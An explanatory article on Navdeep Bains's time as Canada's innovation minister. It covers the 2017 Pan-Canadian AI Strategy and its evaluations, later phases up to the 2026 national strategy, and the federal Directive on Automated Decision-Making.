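# Navdeep Bains as Canadian innovation minister and the 2017 Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

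## Bains's office and how Canada came to fund AI

Navdeep Bains is a Canadian Liberal politician who ran the federal government's industry and science department under Prime Minister Justin Trudeau from November 2015 to January 2021. In March 2017, the government announced C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a programme to recruit and train AI researchers. Bains announced the Digital Charter, a set of principles for digital policy, in 2019 and introduced Bill C-11, a privacy bill with rules for automated decisions, in 2020.

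Bains's department was Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The strategy's money went to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit research organisation based in Toronto, and supported work at three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Because the strategy involved so many organisations, identifying Bains's own part in it takes some care.

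### The minister and his powers

Bains worked as a financial analyst at Ford before he entered Parliament in 2004. He lost his seat in 2011 and won a new one in October 2015, when the Liberals took power. The House of Commons of Canada's *Roles*, the official list of his posts, gives his time as minister as 4 November 2015 to 12 January 2021. Hemmadi (2021) reported the change for the business newsroom The Logic on 12 January, the day it happened, in *Cabinet shuffle sees Navdeep Bains step down after five years*, so the accounts that date his departure to 20 January are mistaken. Bains stayed on as an ordinary member of Parliament until that September.

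Bains's title changed once, on 20 November 2019, from Minister of Innovation, Science and Economic Development to Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, though the department kept its old name. His portfolio also shrank, because the six regional development agencies, which fund local businesses and projects, moved to Mélanie Joly, according to the cabinet list that accompanied the Office of the Prime Minister's *Prime Minister welcomes new Cabinet*.

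Canada's *Department of Industry Act* (1995) puts the minister in charge of the department and makes him responsible for federal matters of industry, technology, science, competition and telecommunications, except where another law assigns them to someone else. He can start and run national programmes, make grants and contributions "to any person", and sign agreements with provinces or any other body. These powers are the legal basis for paying an outside organisation like CIFAR to run a programme. The minister can also bring bills to Parliament, as Bains did with Bill C-11.

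However, Bains did not control the budget, which was the responsibility of the finance minister, Bill Morneau. In Bains's mandate letter, the Office of the Prime Minister (2015) told him to pursue his priorities through the usual cabinet and legislative processes, "including our first Budget". Any large new programme therefore needed both Morneau's and Trudeau's agreement.

That letter does not mention AI. Bains was to restore the long-form census, extend broadband and develop an "Innovation Agenda", with more support for business incubators and regional clusters of firms. Kirsty Duncan, the science minister, belonged to a team of ministers that Bains led. In her letter, the Office of the Prime Minister (2015) asked her to look at ways to strengthen support for fundamental research, but it did not mention AI either. So the strategy arose during the government's first sixteen months and was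 not an election promise that Bains had orders to carry out.

Bains was a longtime Liberal organiser, and a former senior official told Hemmadi that his ties to Trudeau and other ministers "made a huge difference" in winning political commitment for the department's proposals. ISED's spending authority rose from C$1.46 billion in 2015–16 to C$3.15 billion in 2019–20. The official spoke anonymously and about the department's work in general, so the comment is evidence that Bains had influence, but not that he pushed for AI in particular.

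### Canadian AI before 2017

Canada was publicly funding AI research long before Bains became minister. CIFAR set up its first programme in the field, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, in 1983. *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* (Smith, 2017) describes the programme as built around the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, date the government-funded basic research behind the field's breakthroughs from 1987 and credit CIFAR and NSERC, the federal granting agency for science and engineering.

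The research that succeeded was in deep learning, a family of methods that use neural networks with many layers. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes an output to the next layer. To train a network to recognise cats, programmers show it many correctly labelled pictures instead of writing rules. A method called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers from the error in the final answer, calculating how a change in each weight would affect that error. This lets the computer adjust all the weights together, whereas changing one weight at a time and checking whether the answers improved would be far too slow in a large network.

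For a long time neural networks did not work very well. Hinton recounts that other methods beat them on the modest datasets of the 1990s. With far more data and computing power, neural networks outperformed those methods. Researchers at the University of Toronto made breakthroughs in speech recognition in 2009 and image classification in 2012, and a group at the Université de Montréal made one in machine translation in 2014. Edmonton had a separate strength in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties for its actions. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta was the leading figure in Edmonton, as Hinton was in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

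This success attracted buyers, and in March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company Hinton had founded with two graduate students. In an interview for *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022), Foteini Agrafioti, who headed the Royal Bank of Canada's AI lab, recalled an "exodus" in which American companies hired Canadian students and professors. Doina Precup, a professor at McGill University in Montreal, told Smith that three years earlier she would not have advised her own PhD graduates to look for research jobs in Canada. Amii's executive director, Cameron Schuler, said his institute had spent 15 years training students who then had nowhere to go in Canada.

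These are recollections, not counts of people leaving, and some come from the heads of organisations that wanted public money or had just received it. But they agree with one another, and they point to two shortages. Universities had too few posts for good researchers, and Canadian companies had too little use for them. A government could address either shortage, and the 2017 strategy mostly addressed the lack of university posts.

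### How the decision came about

By early 2017 Ottawa was already funding AI research on a large scale, but only in Montreal and through a general competition. In September 2016 a federal research fund had granted three institutions there C$93.6 million for work on deep learning. The entrepreneurs Tomi Poutanen and Jordan Jacobs and the Toronto professor Richard Zemel wanted something comparable for Toronto, and had set out to raise money for an independent machine learning institute, which became Vector.

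Their campaign went public in January, when Zemel and Hinton contributed to an opinion article in the Globe and Mail. The article called for a world-leading institute in Toronto and a "very significant funding commitment" to build it. The University of Toronto advertised the article in *Artificial intelligence is the future, and Canada can seize it* (2017).

Within a week, Jonathan Schaeffer, dean of science at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, replied in a letter to the same newspaper, *Artificial intelligence in Canada* (Schaeffer, 2017). He asked why a national effort should pass over the centres that already existed, and cited a ranking that put his university third in the world in AI and machine learning, with Toronto seventh. He wrote that a Toronto institute would mainly solve the University of Toronto's problem of having its researchers scattered across full buildings. He also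 mentioned the federal grant to Montreal.

The budget came out on 22 March, about ten weeks after that exchange, and its AI strategy covered all three places. David McFarlane, who was Bains's director of policy, later told Hemmadi that the rest of the world was waking up to AI and Canada wanted to keep and attract the best people. "Out of all of the innovation work, it was an easy one to back," he said. University administrators, start-ups and large corporations had all lobbied for it. The difficulty was accommodating what McFarlane called "active regional lobbies" while still treating the strategy as one venture.

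McFarlane was speaking almost five years later about a policy he had worked on and was proud of, so one should discount the ease he describes a little. His account of the regional lobbying is easier to trust, because Schaeffer's letter shows that the rivalry was open at the time. Having three hubs made scientific sense, since each city had an AI pioneer, and it also meant that every region with a strong claim got something. It's hard to say which consideration mattered more, and the two may never have conflicted, since the cities with the best researchers also had the best lobbyists.

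McFarlane also said the money went to researchers rather than companies because AI at the time was "largely academic", apart from Google's sorting of cat videos from dog videos. That slightly overstates the case. Google had bought Hinton's company four years earlier, and the exodus happened because American firms had found commercial uses for the work. His description fits Canadian business better, since Canadian companies had found few such uses.

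CIFAR did more than distribute the money. Its president, Bernstein, wrote that the government wanted a pan-Canadian initiative and turned to CIFAR "to develop and implement" it. If that is right, the federal government chose the aim and the national scope, and CIFAR worked out much of the design. Bernstein had an obvious interest in this account, but the budget gives it some support because it was vague about how the strategy would work. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *2017 Budget Commentary* (2017) found "some ambiguity" in a mandate to both increase the supply of Canadian talent and attract companies investing in AI to Canada.

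Morneau was the strategy's public face in its first days. He put it in his budget and promoted it to the Calgary Chamber of Commerce, where he spoke of connecting "centres of expertise like Edmonton" to Toronto-Waterloo and Montreal (Morneau, 2017, *Budget 2017*). On 30 March he attended the launch of the Vector Institute with Ontario's premier and Toronto's mayor. Trudeau had highlighted the strategy earlier that day, according to the Department of Finance Canada's news release *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which quotes Morneau but does not mention Bains.

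Duncan's role is the hardest to determine. Fundamental research was in her remit, and a science minister would be expected to have a view on C$125 million for researchers, but McFarlane describes no role for her. The evidence suggests that Bains's office took up a proposal that universities and companies were already pressing, supported it inside government and helped settle its regional structure, but it does not show that he devised the strategy. Trudeau also seems not to have considered it Bains's main achievement. When Bains left cabinet, the Office of the Prime Minister issued a notice crediting him with a space strategy, the Strategic Innovation Fund and work on the pandemic, but did not mention AI.

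### The AI money beside the larger programmes

That omission makes more sense next to the rest of the 2017 budget, in which the two largest innovation programmes were each more than seven times the size of the AI strategy. The trade publication Research Money listed sixteen innovation measures, with AI the fifth largest. These are five of them:

| Measure in Budget 2017 | Amount (C$ million) | Period |
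|---|---|---|
| Strategic Innovation Fund | 1,260 | five years |
| Superclusters | 950 | five years |
| Venture Capital Catalyst Initiative | 400 | three years |
| Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | 125 | booked in 2016–17 |
| CIFAR's other work | 35 | five years |

The Strategic Innovation Fund, ten times the size of the AI strategy, supports business investment in sectors such as clean technology and agri-food. Superclusters are regional consortia of companies, universities and other bodies that develop technology together with federal help. Not all of the C$950 million for superclusters was new. The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences told its members that the government was drawing it from money already set aside for innovation networks, transit and green infrastructure.

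The budget suggested that the AI community might organise its own supercluster, although Research Money's *Canada lacks the institutional structure to invest in the future* described the scheme as still "far-from defined". One of the consortia that later won funding was for AI. The Strategic Innovation Fund also went on to finance companies that use AI. Ottawa therefore spent more on AI under Bains than the C$125 million, which was for people and research. The money for companies came mostly from programmes that were not specifically for AI.

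For CIFAR, however, the sum was large, more than three times what the same budget gave it for everything else over five years. The government charged the whole amount to the fiscal year ending on 31 March, which had nine days left, although CIFAR was to spend the money over the following five years.

### The claim to be first

People in Canadian AI often describe the 2017 strategy as the world's first national AI strategy, and Hemmadi repeats the description. But the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) in October 2016, five months before the Canadian budget.

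The American plan set seven priorities for federally funded research: long-term investment, collaboration between humans and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared datasets, standards for measurement, and the research workforce. It covered a much broader range of subjects than the Canadian programme, which consisted mainly of research posts and training. The US government had invested about US$1.1 billion in unclassified research on AI-related technologies in 2015 alone.

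The 2016 US plan did not set agendas for individual agencies, Federal News Network reported at the time, but left them to pursue its objectives within their own missions and budgets. It covered only research, and a companion report dealt with broader policy questions. Some Americans did not regard it as a national strategy. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, was still arguing two years later that the country should develop one. In February 2019, a presidential order launched what NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the update to the 2016 plan, calls a whole-of-government strategy.

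But the same strictness would weaken Canada's claim, because the 2017 strategy was not whole-of-government either. It was a research and talent programme. Canadian Underwriter's *Ottawa promises funding to address risk of food contaminated by listeria* (2017) quotes the budget document describing it as a strategy "for research and talent". The United States was first if a published research plan counts as a strategy. The claim worth making for Canada is the narrower one that it was ahead of the United States in having a strategy with its own money and an organisation to carry it out.

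### Later career

Bains left Parliament in 2021 and worked as an executive at the bank CIBC and then at the telecommunications company Rogers. On 21 November 2026 the Ontario Liberal Party elected him leader on the third ballot with 50.3% of the vote, against 49.7% for Lee Fairclough, according to CP24's *Navdeep Bains named new Ontario Liberal leader* (2026). He did not yet have a seat in the provincial legislature.

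## How the 2017 AI strategy spent its money and what followed

The 2017 strategy paid mainly for professors and their graduate students. Bains's department, ISED, funded CIFAR under a contribution agreement, a contract in which a department pays an outside body for stated purposes and receives reports on the results. CIFAR then made funding agreements with Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute, which passed money on to researchers. ISED administered its agreement with CIFAR and monitored CIFAR's progress, but it did not choose the researchers.

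ISED (2022) evaluated its funding to CIFAR and found that the three institutes received 93%, while CIFAR kept 7% for administration, coordination and a programme called AI & Society. The strategy's largest item was the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which were to get C$86.5 million, or 69% of the C$125 million budget. That money went through the institutes and is included in their 93%. If the 93/7 split held for the whole budget, the institutes had about C$30 million for their other work and CIFAR had a little under C$9 million.

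Spending started slowly. CIFAR's revenue from the strategy was C$87,000 in 2017, C$5.7 million in 2018 and C$22.8 million in 2019. By 2021 the total had reached C$66.1 million, about 53% of the C$125 million. At the shares above, about C$61.5 million of this was for the institutes and C$4.6 million for CIFAR. This pace was consistent with the chairs' schedule, since each chair lasted five years and CIFAR had announced the first 29 only in 2018.

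### What a chair paid for

An institute nominated a researcher for an award and CIFAR approved the choice. The researcher could spend the award on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administrative costs, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED examined one institute's spending between January 2019 and March 2021 and found that 42% went to graduate students' salaries and training and 40% to the salary supplement. This confirmed to officials that much of the money supported students. The similar share spent on raising professors' pay makes sense for a programme that had to compete with Google and Facebook.

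The awards were fairly modest. If the 105 chairs active in March 2021 had shared the C$86.5 million equally, each would have received about C$824,000, or C$165,000 a year. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs, another federal programme for attracting leading scientists, offer awards of C$10 million over seven years. Ottawa therefore funded many AI posts at a moderate level instead of a few at a very high one. Of the 51 chairholders who answered a survey question about other public funding, 43 also held grants from the federal granting agencies.

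CIFAR's 7% paid for much less visible work. The AI & Society programme brought researchers and policymakers together to discuss subjects like medical ethics and the effect of AI on inequality. It held 22 events in four years. Each year, between 84% and 89% of participants said they had encountered new ideas there, though that is an easy result for a workshop to achieve.

### The 2022 evaluation

ISED's own evaluation branch assessed the strategy together with CIFAR's other research programmes. The evaluators interviewed 31 people, surveyed researchers, reviewed documents and performance data, and wrote five case studies, three of them on the institutes. The survey had a 30% response rate, and only 52 of the 219 responses came from people in the AI strategy.

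The clearest results are the counts of people:

| Fiscal year | Chairs recruited | Chairs retained | Students and postdoctoral researchers supervised at the institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | – | – | 504 |
| 2018–19 | 20 | 23 | 663 |
| 2019–20 | 44 | 36 | 1,152 |
| 2020–21 | 55 | 50 | 1,431 |

CIFAR counted a chair as recruited if the award was meant to bring someone in, and as retained if it was meant to keep someone already there. The total of 105 chairs in March 2021 exceeded the target of 85. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers nearly tripled, but some of that growth may not be new training, because the count covers everyone the institutes' members supervised and so rose whenever an institute admitted a professor who already had students.

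Among survey respondents from the strategy, 39 of 52 agreed that it helped attract highly qualified AI people to Canada, and 38 of 52 agreed that it helped keep them. Three-quarters had considered a similar job abroad. This is consistent with the chairs having changed some decisions, but people who considered a job abroad would not necessarily have taken one. The survey also went to people who had accepted a chair, so it can't show how many researchers declined one and left.

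ISED acknowledged that many interviewees helped run the programme or benefited from it, which may have made their answers too favourable. The groups interviewed included CIFAR's managers and board, federal officials, universities and the institutes, but not companies. Much of the performance data came from researchers' own annual reports, where the evaluators found implausibly high values and double counting, particularly for publications in CIFAR's other programmes. In ISED's *Management Response and Action Plan*, officials accepted the findings and promised to deal with the recommendations by 31 March 2023.

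The evaluators could not isolate the effect of Ottawa's funding because provinces and companies also funded the institutes. They instead asked interviewees, who had an interest in the answer, to estimate what difference the federal money had made. Canada climbed 20 places in a ranking of countries by net migration of people with AI skills, but the climb was measured from 2015, two years before the strategy existed.

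Some of the targets were also too low to mean much. The strategy had 202 partnerships in 2020–21 against a target of 46, but it already had 52 in its first year. Chairholders took part in 118 international policy consultations against a target of five. The strategy probably brought researchers to Canada and kept others there, but nobody has measured how many would have come or stayed without it.

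### The dispute over who benefited

Even if the strategy attracted talent, Canada might not have benefited most from it. Louis Têtu, chief executive of Coveo, a Quebec City company that makes AI search and customer-service tools, told Hemmadi that too much of the benefit from Canadian education and research was going to foreign firms. He cited Facebook, which announced a Montreal research lab under McGill professor Joelle Pineau in September 2017, six months after the budget.

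Têtu said Canada had serious questions to ask itself "when the head of AI at McGill is on the Facebook payroll." He compared the arrangement to giving a foreign drug company first option on the most valuable molecules from a publicly funded medical institute. The government had not treated the lab as a problem, and Trudeau and CIFAR's president both attended the announcement.

The three scientists at the centre of the strategy also worked with American-owned technology companies. By early 2022 Hinton had a role at Google and Bengio had one at ServiceNow, a Californian software company that had bought his start-up, Element AI. Sutton spent most of his working time at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, which had opened a lab in Edmonton in 2017. The strategy allowed such arrangements, and people interviewed for the 2022 evaluation said that joint positions with industry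 helped draw researchers to the chairs.

Garth Gibson, who ran the Vector Institute, rejected the claim that profits were flowing abroad unfairly. He told Hemmadi that Canadian scientists had found something very valuable "and Canadian companies didn't know what to do with it", whereas the world's biggest companies did. He pointed out that 35 of Vector's 46 industry sponsors were Canadian. He also cited TD Bank's 2018 purchase of Layer 6, an AI start-up whose founders, Poutanen and Jacobs, had helped start Vector.

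Sutton replied that foreign labs were good for Canada. He said DeepMind had 25 researchers in Edmonton, all doing fundamental science and "all part of the tax base". He and other University of Alberta professors had themselves moved to Canada from the United States. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, added that Sutton, Hinton and Bengio were still training students, most of whom would join or start other companies locally.

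McFarlane defended the original choice by recalling that AI was largely academic in 2017. Elissa Strome, who ran the strategy at CIFAR, said the researchers published their work openly, so anyone could profit from it. But a published method is worth most to companies with the data, computing power and engineers to use it, and by Gibson's account those companies were mostly foreign.

Everyone in this argument had a stake in it. Gibson and Strome ran organisations that depended on the strategy, Alphabet paid Sutton, and Têtu needed to hire from the same pool of graduates as Facebook. Coveo was doing well, having raised C$215 million on the Toronto Stock Exchange in November 2021. Bains's successor, François-Philippe Champagne, cited it as an example of what Canadian AI could achieve.

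The disagreement is largely about what would have happened otherwise. Têtu's comparison works best if Pineau might have gone to a Canadian company instead. But many researchers had left Canada before 2017, so the realistic alternative to a Facebook lab in Montreal was often one in California, and then Canada would have lost the teaching as well as the profits. Sutton and Linke have the better argument on that point, but they don't address whether Ottawa should have helped Canadian companies use the research while it paid for the researchers.

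In February 2020, while Bains was still minister, a working group of the federal advisory council on AI called for government support for commercialisation, or turning research into products that companies can sell. Its proposals included subsidising businesses to work with researchers, having the government itself buy AI technology, and funding computing resources, according to Hemmadi.

### The second phase

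The response came in the budget of April 2021, three months after Bains had left cabinet. It provided up to C$443.8 million over ten years, which ISED breaks down as follows:

| Purpose | Amount (C$ million) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR's AI talent and research programmes | 162.2 |
| Superclusters, to commercialise AI | 125 |
| The three institutes' work with companies | 60 |
| CIFAR's other research programmes | 48 |
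| Computing capacity for AI researchers | 40 |
| Standards for AI | 8.6 |

Commercialisation through the superclusters and the institutes got C$185 million, or 42% of the total. Talent was still the largest single item, but it averaged about C$16 million a year over ten years, roughly what CIFAR was already receiving for the strategy, so almost all the growth was in other areas. The government added another C$174 million in its 2024 Fall Economic Statement, according to ISED's summary of both phases, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

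The main evidence on the strategy's results is ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). Its title page is dated January 2025, which can't be right because the evaluation covers the period to 31 March 2025. The true date is most likely January 2026. ISED's evaluation plan of June 2025 (ISED, 2025) still listed the work as continuing into the 2025–26 fiscal year, which runs from April 2025 to March 2026, and ISED's index of evaluations files the finished document under that year.

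The evaluators interviewed 38 people and used five surveys. The response rate was 60% among chairholders but only 20% to 30% among the institutes' industry partners. The evaluators had little data on results for some early-stage projects.

The chairs programme continued to grow, reaching 129 chairs in 2023–24 against a target of 135 by March 2026. In the survey, 42% of chairholders said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. But Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, according to a ranking cited by ISED from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. Canada dropped from second place, behind the United States, to sixth. It had continued to add researchers, but more slowly than other countries.

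Only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI as of 2024, which put Canada 28th in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Many firms sold their intellectual property or moved abroad, and American companies dominated acquisitions of Canadian AI intellectual property. This supports much of Têtu's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence of whether the second phase worked, because little of the new money had reached companies by then. The superclusters, now called Global Innovation Clusters, had paid out about C$21 million of their C$125 million by the end of 2023–24.

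Companies that did get help generally reported good results, though the figures varied by source. In the institutes' own data for 2024–25, between 67% and 100% of partners reported new or improved products, services or processes. In the surveys, 53% of partners said they had developed at least one new AI solution after working with an institute. For the clusters, project reports forecast 562 new jobs by 2025–26, while survey responses suggested about 162 so far.

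The computing money was spent even more slowly. Training a modern AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the C$40 million was meant to give AI researchers dedicated access to them through the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a non-profit organisation. Most stages of the project ran one to two years late. Buying the equipment was slow because supplies were limited and many organisations were involved. The institutes and the national bodies then had to agree on how to share it. The Alliance spent none of the C$619,000 planned for 2022–23.

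Demand rose sharply during the delay, especially with the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In its 2024 budget, the government promised C$2 billion for AI computing, fifty times the original sum. The evaluators recommended that ISED apply the lessons of the smaller project to the larger one and improve coordination among its AI programmes, which was mostly informal.

### The 2026 strategy

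On 4 June 2026 the government published a new national strategy, "AI for All", under Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the strategy's spending at more than C$2 billion across new and previously announced measures.

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) keeps the central parts of the 2017 design, including CIFAR and the three institutes, and expands the chairs programme from 130 researchers to nearly 200. But research talent is now one part of a much wider plan that also covers privacy and online safety laws, AI training for the public, and computing infrastructure under Canadian control.

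In the document, the government concedes that "too much Canadian innovation is captured and scaled elsewhere," a complaint that executives like Têtu had been making. It promises C$130 million for commercialisation programmes at the institutes, including support for people who want to found companies, and another C$700 million worth of affordable computing for small and medium-sized businesses. It also says it will become an important customer for Canadian technology companies, as the advisory council's working group had proposed six years earlier.

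A C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund is a bigger departure from the 2017 strategy, which paid for research and left the commercial returns to whoever could use the results. The fund would let the government sometimes take ownership stakes in promising AI companies, so that the public shares in the profits if they succeed.

The new strategy also aims for a fivefold increase in business adoption of AI, from 12% of companies today to 60% by 2034. The 12% is a Statistics Canada figure for the year to mid-2025. It may not be comparable with the 4.7% in the earlier evaluation, so the difference may not mean that adoption more than doubled in about a year.

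Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). The criticism seems fair for the growth fund, at least. The strategy says the government may buy stakes in the most promising companies, but not how it will choose them or what would happen if a foreign buyer made an offer for one.

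## What Bains said about AI ethics, trust and risk

The 2017 strategy focused mostly on producing AI research. Apart from CIFAR's small AI & Society programme, it did little about how people should use the results. Bains co-wrote a short article on that question in December 2018 with Scott Brison. As president of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, Brison was responsible for the rules that departments follow.

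### The article with Scott Brison

The text survives as *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence for All Canadians*, an undated page on the website of BrainStation, a training company. BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association's *Caution is necessary as artificial intelligence continues to shift the Canadian digital* (2018) quotes it from Techvibes, a Canadian technology news site, so it seems to have first appeared there. Techcouver (2022) reports that Techvibes was later renamed and its articles ended up on BrainStation's blog. Bains and Brison wrote that Canada was hosting a G7 conference on AI "this week", which dates the article to the week of 6 December 2018.

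The ministers wrote that AI could help government services, for example by cutting backlogs, but that the "benefits from AI must not come at the expense of the rights of Canadians". They said Canadians would get "meaningful explanations" of government work done by machines, and humans would ensure that decisions "are applied responsibly". They acknowledged that AI systems could be biased but added that AI could also reveal people's biases.

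Most of this concerned Brison's responsibilities, not Bains's. Brison's ministry was drafting the underlying policy, a directive for federal departments, along with a questionnaire for assessing a system's impact. Jane Philpott, who had succeeded Brison, launched the directive on 4 March 2019. The announcement, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), quotes Philpott and the procurement minister but not Bains, although he had publicly endorsed the directive.

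### How the federal directive works

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply, according to AGORA's copy, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. It applies when technology makes or helps make an administrative decision, which is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to let a person into Canada.

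According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI if they replace or assist human judgement, even when an officer makes the final decision. It does not cover a program that only applies an age limit written into a regulation, because that takes no judgement.

Before deploying a system, a department must fill in the questionnaire and publish the results. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Nearly two-thirds of those points come from questions about the system's data and its effects on people. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards and consultation.

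If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it takes 15% off its risk score. Otherwise the risk score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels. These are some of the requirements for each level in the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
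|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | One expert | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | One expert | A human only | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Two experts | A human only | The Treasury Board |

Suppose a system for screening applications scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where a human has to make every final decision. If the department also has 62 safeguard points, just over the 80% mark, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system then drops to Level II, where it may make final decisions on its own. With 61 safeguard points, it would have stayed at Level III.

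Departments also score themselves. Under the instructions, they must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that knows little about its system can get a lower risk score than one that has studied its own closely. Expert review is meant to catch such problems from Level II upwards. But the reviewer can be a government employee or a paid contractor, and a department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

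The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It doesn't apply to provinces, private companies, the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. National security systems are also exempt, although Treasury Board officials encourage departments to follow as many of the rules as they can.

### The article's claims against the rules

The promise about rights went further than the directive. The directive does not prohibit any use of automation. The Treasury Board can approve it even at Level IV, which is for decisions with very high, often irreversible impacts. The directive covers facial recognition when officials use it to pick people out for extra scrutiny, but doesn't ban it. It usefully requires departments to examine and manage risks to people's rights, but doesn't guarantee that nobody's rights will suffer.

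The article offered no new protection with regard to companies, which were Bains's responsibility. Daniel Therrien, the federal privacy commissioner, was already arguing in 2018 that Canadians needed "stronger privacy laws, not more permissive ones." Bains did not introduce Bill C-11 until 2020. The bill would have put duties on firms that automate decisions.

The government did better on explanations, coming close to what Bains and Brison had promised. For the lowest-impact systems, a department must publish a general account of how the system reaches its common results. For the highest-impact ones, it must give people a plain-language explanation whenever it denies them a benefit or service. Explanations must also cover how to challenge a decision, where appropriate.

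The ministers' sentence about humans was more ambiguous. It could mean that a person would check each decision, which is not true at Levels I and II. It could also have the weaker meaning that became policy, which is that a senior official is responsible for every system's compliance, whatever its level.

The ministers wrote that the government was exploring automated ways to scan for bias and flag decisions for human reviewers. The directive requires departments to set up tests for unintended bias in both the data and the model before launch. The ministers also made the reasonable point that AI can expose human bias. A system trained on officers' past decisions may turn down one group more often than another, and that pattern could reveal that the officers had been unfair. But the same system would repeat the unfairness if nobody looked for it, and the directive does not require departments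 to examine the earlier human decisions.

Carlo Javier, who wrote the BC association's critique, objected that this reasoning leads to collecting ever more personal data. That doesn't quite follow, since a department could look for bias in records it already holds. But it may still need details such as ethnicity to compare groups, so Javier's privacy concern is fair.

### The directive since 2019

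Departments were slow to publish assessments. Early on, the Globe and Mail found only one, submitted by the Treasury Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications professor at Concordia University, told the publication that critics doubted whether a questionnaire was strong enough and thought the score left room for interpretation.

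CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that there were 18 assessments by April 2024. The researcher Joanna Redden had compiled a database of 303 uses of AI by federal bodies. The Logic said the database drew on access-to-information requests, news reports and parliamentary documents.

The 285 cases were not necessarily breaches of the rules. Redden counted pilots and internal uses, and the Treasury Board replied that many federal applications have no direct impact on individuals or businesses. But outsiders couldn't check which of the remaining systems should have had an assessment. Nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, so other departments had contributed few.

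The directive is still in force. Treasury Board officials completed a fourth review and published an updated text in June 2025, according to a presentation by their director for responsible AI, *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025). Etemad (2026) writes in *SCITUS* that systems from before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to meet the new requirements. In June 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, still listed compliance with the directive as a condition for pilots that use AI to process access-to-information requests.

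The government has also become more open about systems outside the directive. In November 2025 it published a register of more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register includes experiments as well as systems in use, but not AI built into low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers.

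*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. It argues that the register describes the technology but leaves out the discretion and training of the staff who work with it, so the public can see that a system exists but can't contest what it does. The directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, but only for the systems it covers, and most systems in the register do not deal with the public.

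### The G7 and the partnership with France

Bains had a more direct role internationally. In March 2018 he and the employment minister, Patty Hajdu, hosted a G7 meeting in Montreal on preparing for the jobs of the future, where the innovation ministers issued a statement in favour of "human-centric" AI. The statement set out shared aims and did not oblige any country to change its laws.

The meeting also led to the Montreal conference of 6 December, held at the offices of Element AI, Bengio's start-up. Bains's October announcement, the Government of Canada's *Canada to host landmark G7 conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), presented AI as a major economic opportunity and a way to attract talent and create jobs. Bains joined a panel on the future of AI and gave the closing remarks, according to the programme in the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains to attend G7 Conference on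 Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Representatives of companies, universities and civil society groups could exchange views at the conference but had no power to set rules.

In their article that week, Bains and Brison announced that Canada was starting work with France on an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel's vision of AI was to be "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". According to Innovating Canada, the panel became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which Canada and France co-founded in 2020. The partnership started with fifteen members, including the United States and the European Union, and brought experts together to write reports and run projects. Governments did not have to act on the results. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the AI policy work of the OECD, and the combined body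 kept the partnership's name.

### The Advisory Council on AI

On 14 May 2019, Bains created a domestic advisory body, the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. The government described its members as leading researchers, academics and business executives (Government of Canada, 2019). Their task was to advise on how to build on Canada's strength in AI "in a way that reflects Canadian values". The council could make recommendations but had no authority over companies or departments.

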